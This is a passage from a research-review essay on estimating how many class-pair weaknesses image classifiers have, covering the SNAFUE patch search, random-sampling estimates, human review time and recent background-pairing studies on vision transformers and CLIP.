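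With images, someone also has to decide when two errors have the same cause. If "cat in a box" and "cat on a carpet" count as different causes, more causes will occur only once and the estimate will rise. The two studies of software had less trouble with this. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested the method only on simulated defects, and there is no direct evidence yet that it works for image classifiers.

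A random sample of class pairs would answer the narrower question of how many pairs have a weakness that SNAFUE can find, and SNAFUE could search the sample without changes. Suppose a researcher searched 1,000 random pairs and, for 20 of them, found a patch that worked on at least half of the images. The estimate would then be that about 2% of all pairs, or 20,000, have such a weakness, with a likely range of roughly 12,000 to 31,000. This would take a fifth as much computation as the published search. Casper and colleagues already have results for the 100 random pairs in their test of search size, but they report only the averages for the ten best.

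### Time to review the results

A person still has to look at the patches and decide what they have in common. Neuhaus and colleagues needed about 45 seconds to review the pictures for one ImageNet class. At that speed, the 963 successful sets from SNAFUE would take 12 hours to review, and all 5,000 sets would take 63 hours. Reviewing the sets from a search of all 999,000 pairs would take about six years of full-time work. These estimates don't include time for testing the explanations or repairing the classifier.

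Grouping similar results reduces the work. Augustin and colleagues' program turned 950,000 images into 19,000 groups, which would take about 240 hours to review at the same speed. They had people check only a small sample, which was enough to estimate the error rate of the whole collection but not to understand each group. A reviewer could also group SNAFUE's results by feature instead of by class pair. Cats make the network mistake envelopes for cartons and photocopiers for printers, so the reviewer could examine both errors together.

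The search could also show reviewers the most serious failures first. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) describes a program in which a stronger vision-language model looks for the weaknesses of a smaller one and catalogues them in groups. Each group has a severity score and the questions that cause the failure. Over several rounds, the program rewrote all the hypotheses people had supplied and found kinds of failure they had not listed. This is evidence that the catalogue can grow without people, but it doesn't show that the severity scores match a person's judgement or save reviewers time.

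Automatic captions could save more time if they were reliable, but the captions for SNAFUE's patches missed the stripes and the colours. For now, a sensible compromise would be to caption every group, test each caption on new images, and have a person review the captions that pass and a random sample of the rest.

### Searches on newer models

No published search from 2025 or 2026 seems to cover thousands of source and target classes on a vision transformer or a CLIP-type model. Several recent studies test such models on very large image sets, but they measure accuracy or look for individual spurious features.

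The closest in scale is by Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, published in November 2026. They cut 12,321 objects out of ImageNet photographs and prepared 1,137 backgrounds with the original object removed, which gives 14 million possible combinations. Instead of testing them all, they ordered the combinations by how different the object's class is from the background's original class. For two classes i and j, a classifier's last layer has lists of weights u_i and u_j, and the distance is

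D(i, j) = 1 − cos(u_i, u_j)

The researchers averaged this distance over ten classifiers and sampled combinations from the whole range. In all 35 models they tested, including vision transformers and CLIP, accuracy fell as the distance grew. Accuracy differed by 9 to 19 percentage points between the most similar and the most dissimilar combinations.

SNAFUE, by contrast, was more successful with similar classes. The two results are compatible because Bersch and colleagues count every wrong answer, while SNAFUE counts only one particular wrong answer. An unusual background can make a network fail without pushing it towards any particular class. The method Bersch and colleagues used makes it possible to study a trend without testing every combination, but an average trend can hide individual weaknesses, and some backgrounds had the opposite effect. The trend also depends on the measure of distance,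 since distances from the WordNet hierarchy gave a different curve.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested CLIP on 396,000 images with changes such as new backgrounds, sizes and viewpoints. For one class, accuracy fell by 10% on average but by more than 50% in one of the eight sets of images. *From What to How* (2025) searched CLIP vision transformers for parts that contributed unusually strongly to confident predictions on images from outside a class. A program flagged these parts across ImageNet's classes, and people then inspected them. Larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at telling true members of a class from misleading images.

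In *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, Li (2026) searched every pairing, but for only eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background. A pairing gives each kind of object a different background, such as trucks on the sea, so there are 40,320 pairings. Li needed to test only the 64 combinations of object and background, because the accuracy on any pairing is the average over its eight combinations. Li used half of 40 ImageNet classifiers, including vision transformers, to find the hardest pairing, then tested it on the other half with new photographs. For the 14 classifiers that passed a check for side effects of pasting objects onto backgrounds, accuracy was 43.7% on the hardest pairing and 50.3% on random pairings.

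Searching all 40,320 pairings may have added little. The hardest pairing Li found that way lowered the accuracy of the 20 held-out classifiers by 6.5 percentage points, while the hardest of just 200 random pairings lowered it by 5.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A small random search can do well here because many pairings share the same difficult combinations, such as aeroplanes in front of buildings. It would be much less likely to find a weakness confined to a single pair among 999,000.
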